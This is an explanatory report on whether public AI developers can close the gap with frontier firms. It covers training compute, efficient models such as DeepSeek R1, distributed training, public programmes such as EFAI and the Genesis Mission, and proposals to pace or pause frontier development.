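The data that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson collected are mixed. By 2025 the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap was steady or growing. The price data are weak evidence about public developers, since a company can spend heavily on training and still sell a model that is cheap to run. MMLU-Pro also has a ceiling, and *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that ten times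 the compute now adds only one or two percentage points to a leading model's score on it.

The argument also assumes that every developer trains models on the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data that other models generate, and frontier firms now rely on both methods.

### What developers have built with less compute

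The best-known low-cost model is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a base model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The company reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000.

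Those figures leave out staff, failed experiments and chip purchases. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's full computing bill would have been about $24 million to $47 million. That is still less than 1% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024.

R1 matters to public developers because they already have the computing power it required. Training V3, its base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The first Apertus 70B used almost twice as much. Yet DeepSeek reported 90% for V3 on the MATH-500 test, before any of R1's long reasoning was added, while Apertus scored 42% when EuroLLM's developers tested it. Differences in testing can't explain a gap of nearly 50 points. DeepSeek had a more efficient network, different data and more experience of post-training.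 Apertus's Swiss team also accepted limits on its data and spread its training over more than 1,000 languages. A public laboratory could therefore improve a great deal without more chips, if it could hire people with the right skills.

But DeepSeek did not treat efficiency as a substitute for scale. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. The Chinese open-weight models of 2026 have stayed fairly close to the frontier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But the strongest of these Chinese models are much larger than any public model, and the companies that build them buy as much computing as they can, even though they use it efficiently.

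#### Small models for one task

A model that does only one job can be far smaller. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Prelude. Google DeepMind built it, but an academic group later reproduced it as OpenFold. In 2025 a researcher at Samsung trained a network with 7 million parameters to solve visual puzzles. It scored 45% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test, higher than many large language models of the time.

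That lead ended two months later, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which could also write software and answer legal questions, passed 90% on the same puzzles. Small specialised models are safest from such competition when they work with unusual data, such as protein data or hospital records. A public body could fund hundreds of them for the price of one large general model. Doing so would be a real departure from the scale-driven path, but the small models would not replace ChatGPT for its users.

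#### Training across many sites

Training one model on computers that are far apart normally requires fast connections. New methods work over ordinary internet connections because the computers compress their results or exchange them less often.

The largest such run known so far, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), produced a 72-billion-parameter model and was open to anyone with suitable machines. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Prelude. The developers report results competitive with those of models from ordinary data centres, but acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Earlier runs were smaller. INTELLECT-1, for example, had 10 billion parameters, and only approved participants could contribute to its training.

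Owners of ordinary graphics cards can take part in training if each computer holds only a few layers of the model. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributing computers trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, with people joining and leaving throughout. These computers processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s with the same nominal computing power would. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so at that speed the same volunteers would need more than two years to train Prelude.

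These methods could help institutions that own scattered machines. If the 1,044 GPUs on California's CENIC AIR network were all H100s and free for this work, they would supply the 600,000 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model in about 38 days at 63% efficiency. In practice it would take longer, because many of the GPUs are slower and students are using them.

Distributed training changes who can take part, but it somewhat increases the computation a model needs, because slow connections waste some of it. By Nesov's estimate, Covenant's model used about 2,700 times less compute than the leading model of 2026. A frontier firm could use the same methods to link its own data centres.

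### Why efficiency may favour the largest developers

The argument for cheap models assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally, but later in 2025 its lead author found evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the improvements responsible.

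They trained small models with and without each of several well-known improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Some overlapped, so one set gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Methods from other studies added less than another tenfold. They could therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

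Much of the rest came from improvements that become more valuable as models grow. The most important was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which is behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to DeepMind's better rule for balancing model size against data.

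If future improvements are similar, the catch-up argument becomes much weaker. Suppose better algorithms make the meek developer 1.5 times as efficient each year instead of 2.8 times, while the leader gets the full benefit. The gap in the earlier table would then peak at 44 points instead of 24, and after ten years it would be 30 points instead of 10.

The exact figures are unreliable because the test models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the estimates for large models extrapolate far beyond that range. Prelude is about 300 times the size of the largest test model, and public models of that size already get most of the Transformer's advantage. The finding is a bigger problem for a university group with a few chips, which might test a good idea, see almost no improvement and abandon it. A public laboratory that wanted to discover new methods would therefore still need a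 lot of computing power to test them at several sizes.

#### Results from the largest firms' internal models

Recent results in mathematics are a different kind of evidence for scale. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices, which takes about n^2.25 operations. In November it released a separate AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25, as Andreas Maier explained that month. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents produced it using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from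 the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

No public model is known to have produced anything comparable. Mathematics always has harder problems, so a large developer should keep its lead there. But the firms have not published how much compute the proofs took, and a smaller model with the same training methods and more time per problem might have produced some of them. Published proofs are also free for everyone to use. A university can benefit from a faster way to multiply matrices without owning the model that produced it.

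#### Learning from stronger models

Some of the success of cheap models comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers written by a stronger, more expensive one. DeepSeek tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When DeepSeek trained the model with its own reinforcement learning, it solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Training it instead on examples from R1, a stronger model, cost less and produced a model that solved 73%.

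In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had an interest in making the accusation. The accusation does not show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

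Public developers such as AI Singapore and the EuroLLM team also build on stronger models, but openly. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that well-funded private companies had pretrained all of the strongest open models of the time. A public developer that builds on stronger models spends little on computing but relies on someone else to train at large scale. If a shock stopped the leading companies from training new models, public developers could still use the existing ones to help train their own for a while, but would then have to improve their models without that help.

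### What public bodies choose when they have money

Public programmes can buy bigger clusters, fund research into new kinds of model, or apply existing AI to public purposes. Most do some of each, so the table gives only the main emphasis.

| Programme | Main emphasis | Relation to the scale-driven path |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Larger clusters | Builds the equipment for it |
| Airbus for AI (a proposal) | A rival to the frontier firms | Follows it, starting from open models |
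| Apertus and OpenEuroLLM | Open language models | Follow it on a small budget |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | New kinds of model | Could leave it |
| Genesis Mission, United States | AI for science | Depends partly on the firms that follow it |
| NAIRR, United States | Computing time for many research projects | Mostly separate from it |

Europe's gigafactories have a planned budget many times larger than EFAI's. The Commission defined each site by its number of chips, and companies that rent large clusters will mostly want to train large models. Researchers could also test new architectures in a gigafactory, so the larger budget doesn't prove that Europe has chosen to copy the frontier firms.

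EFAI is the best candidate for an approach that relies less on scale, though descriptions of it vary. Le Fil IA presents it as a laboratory for new architectures, while Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Chips used for one aim are unavailable for the other. A government that wants independence within a few years will prefer scaling, a known method, to research that may fail, and would have an obvious reason to redirect the laboratory after another export order.

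Pressure to hurry is already strong. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy says Europe must catch up by some point between late 2027 and mid-2028. To match the compute of the leading models by then, a public developer starting from Apertus would have to make its training runs about 900 times larger in 12 months or 2,000 times larger in 18, assuming that compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year. The gigafactories are not due to open until mid-2028. The deadline makes sense only if Europe relies on better methods, concentrates on particular uses, or counts access to foreign models as catching up.

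*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, considers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful European project would be so expensive. Governments that followed this advice would still rely on models built by scaling, but would not pay to train them.

#### The Genesis Mission

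The US government has put much of its own effort into AI for science. The White House announced the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the headline cost at $5 billion.

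The Department of Energy has spread its Genesis Mission money widely. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, and the department's July announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), places them in energy, basic science and national security. In October the department added 12 projects in the programme's second phase. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million for the new awards, or about $13 million each. That is enough to build specialised models and connect them to laboratory equipment, but far too little to train a frontier model.

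The mission still relies on frontier firms. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. Anthropic is contributing even though President Trump told agencies in February to stop using its products. Parts of Genesis fit what Tan and colleagues call "outsourced provision", in which a government has private laboratories supply models and computing. Scientists who build their work around a company's model may have to pay for it when the credits run out.

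It is also unclear how much of the public money is new. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting other research funds to Genesis were wrong. If the reports were right, the government would be moving money from one kind of public science to another.

Genesis shows that a well-funded government does not have to build a chatbot. It focuses on uses that companies might neglect, but leaves most of the work on general models to them.

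#### Private work on new architectures

Private developers can also change their methods. Several well-known researchers are working on "world models", which learn how objects and spaces behave as well as how people write about them. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes start-ups founded by Fei-Fei Li and by Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wants a system that can predict the consequences of its own actions. Another founder, Louis Castricato, left a research degree at Brown University because he felt that there were no fundamental questions left in language models.

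Investors were willing to fund this work without any shock to the frontier firms. The start-ups, including LeCun's company in Paris, can also pay more than universities, so EFAI will have to compete with them for staff. Public funding is better suited to ideas that might take ten years to produce anything, or whose results would be hard to sell. But a world model that worked well on a small cluster might work better on a large one, and its developers would then face the same pressure to scale up as language model developers.

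### Limits on scale for everyone

If governments or companies limited the growth of training, public developers would not be the only ones giving up scale. Some employees of the frontier firms want such limits. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. They say competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down by itself.

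Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and powers to set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

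The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend).

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably slows progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers continue their experiments in the meantime, so they can start in January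 with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting periods have more effect because they slow the research itself. The table gives median forecasts from Lifland's group for two milestones, assuming companies kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
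| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 14-day wait would delay its arrival by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results are weak confirmation, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland's group favours a longer slowdown under an international agreement that caps the computing power companies use for research.

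#### How long a pause would have to be

A pause would help public models catch up only if their developers kept working. The time needed depends on three things:

pause needed = lag ÷ (public speed − frontier speed)

OLMo 3.1 was 15 to 21 months behind the frontier on three tests. If the frontier firms stopped completely, OLMo's developers would need 15 to 21 months to catch up at the frontier's normal rate of progress, or 30 to 42 months at half that rate. If the firms only slowed to half their normal rate, a public developer progressing at the full rate would also need 30 to 42 months. If the firms and public developers all stopped, the gap would stay the same.

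The calculation can also use compute. Apertus would have to increase its effective compute 180-fold to match the leading model of 2026.

| Yearly growth in the public developer's effective compute | Time to close a 180-fold gap |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 1.4-fold (cheaper hardware only) | 15 years |
| 2-fold | 7.5 years |
| 3.9-fold (cheaper hardware and better algorithms) | 3.8 years |
| 5-fold (the frontier's recent growth in raw compute) | 3.2 years |

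The 3.9-fold row uses the growth that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume for a developer on a fixed budget. That growth is probably too high for a pause, because frontier firms discover many of the better algorithms and their orders pay for much of the progress in chips. The growth in the 5-fold row would require public budgets to increase every year.

If every frontier firm stopped training for six weeks while public compute grew fivefold a year, the compute gap between Apertus and the leading model would fall only from 180 times to about 150. Anthropic's actual delay would have a smaller effect, because it applies only to that company's pretraining and its rivals can continue. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, which would be enough for the better public models to catch up on some tests. Gould and Bostock doubt that his current proposals would provide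 that much time.

The answer also depends on which developers a pause covers. American and European rules have used training compute of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP as thresholds for extra attention. All the public models compared earlier are below both, so their developers could keep training if governments banned only runs above one of these limits. Apertus's training compute could grow about 14-fold before reaching 10^26, which would take about 20 months at fivefold growth a year. It would then have a thirteenth of the compute of the existing leading model, which would remain available unless the frontier firms had to withdraw it. After reaching the limit, public and private developers would both have to improve their models through better methods and data.
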